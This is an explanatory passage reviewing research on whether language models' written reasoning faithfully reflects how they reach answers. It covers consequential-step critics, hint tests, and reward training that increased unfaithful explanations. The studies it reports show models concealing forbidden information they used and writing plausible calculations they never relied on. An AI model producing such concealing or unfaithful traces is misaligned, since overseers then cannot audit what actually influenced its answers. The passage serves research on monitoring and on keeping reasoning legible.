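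Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. They then asked language models, not people, to find these steps from the text. Models without special training did poorly, so the researchers trained some of them as critics on measured examples. The table shows what percentage of the critics' top-ranked 0.5% of steps were consequential, compared with about 2% for steps picked at random.

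| Trace ends in | Critics | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Right answer | 8–16% | 72% |

The ceiling is below 100% because the measurements are noisy. The critics nearly reached it for wrong answers, but this may have been easy, since the consequential step in those traces was often the one that stated the final answer. For right answers, the critics found far fewer of the steps that had led the model to a solution.

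Human experts might notice things that these critics missed, but the result suggests that much of the information isn't in the wording. Some of it may be inside the model. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that simple classifiers can identify important steps from the model's internal activations.

Advantage also has a limitation, which Du and colleagues acknowledge. A step that the calculation needs can have an advantage near zero because it was predictable. For example, if a model is almost certain to write "385 / 5 = 77" next, writing it barely changes the probability of the final answer.

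This matters most on easy problems. Responses to the GSM8K school problems that Levy and colleagues used were less likely to contain a consequential step than responses to AIME competition problems, almost all of which contained at least one. Consequential steps were also rarer when the model's reasoning mode was on. Most of the arithmetic in Levy and colleagues' study may therefore have been redundant for the models, with stock phrases accounting for many of the changes. They expect similar results on harder problems but haven't tested this. Repeating the study with such problems could show whether readers do better when the steps affect the answer.

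Du and colleagues also found a case in which almost all the visible reasoning was redundant. They asked a small reasoning model whether people in real-life anecdotes were in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that by itself made a measurable difference to the verdict. With a hint suggesting the answer, only 15% did, though the model still wrote out its reasoning.

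### The case for legible reasoning

A reader who wants to check an answer may not need a faithful trace. In the example with the older report, a doctor who knows the formula can confirm the patient's values and the subtraction, and accept 128 even if the model copied it. Faithfulness matters when the doctor wants to know whether the model will be right about the next patient, or whether it relied on something it shouldn't have.

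If the trace were unreadable, the doctor couldn't check the calculation, and nobody could see whether it mentioned the older report. Researchers could still delete passages or have the model finish the trace many times, which might show that a passage mattered but not what it contributed.

Traces also contain information that final answers leave out. Young searched traces and final answers for words connected with the hints and found them, on average, in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is crude, but a gap this large suggests that hiding traces, or making them illegible, would remove a lot of evidence about what influenced the models.

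Traces may also be more faithful on hard problems. Studies that Du and colleagues review found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model that can't calculate an LDL without writing down the steps is less able to reach the answer another way while appearing to follow them.

### Rewarding models for well-rated traces

A reward based on ratings could weaken whatever connection there is between clear traces and faithful ones. Suppose the model copied 128 from the older report. An honest trace would be:

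> The older report gives an LDL of 128, so I'll use that.

Raters would probably prefer the full calculation, because its steps are better explained. Training on their ratings would then teach the model to write a calculation whether or not it had used one. Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated the general problem in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), where they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

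In *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov tested rewards that depend only on text. In one task, a Llama model chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about a worker, such as a toolmaker, and was told not to rely on stereotypes about professions. In the other, it solved algebra problems with the solution included in the prompt, and was told not to use that solution. An existing reward model scored the responses, and the researchers trained the Llama model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

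They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the stereotyped or correct answer only when the forbidden information was in the prompt, and the explanation didn't mention using that information.

| Training | Unfaithful, pronoun task | Unfaithful, algebra task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 24.8% |
| Reward model sees only the text | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Reward model also sees a notice of forbidden influence | 12.3% | 23.6% |

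To produce the notice, the researchers removed the forbidden information and ran the model again. If the model no longer gave the stereotyped or correct answer, they added a sentence to the original response stating that the model had used the information. The reward model could then penalize use of the information whether or not the original response disclosed it.

The harm depended on the reward model; with a different one, text-only training left the rates almost unchanged, at 13.2% and 25.7%. A simpler rule for adding the notice that didn't require knowing the right answer worked on the pronoun task but not on the algebra task. The remedy is promising, but it requires researchers to know in advance what information a model might misuse and how to remove it.

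Neither reward model was trained specifically on clarity ratings, and the experiments gave the model an especially strong incentive to hide what it used, because they forbade it to use certain information. A reward for clarity alone might do less damage. Developers who want to try one could run hint tests before and after training. If clarity scores rise while models mention fewer of the hints they use, the training has made traces more pleasant to read but less informative about how the models reach their answers.
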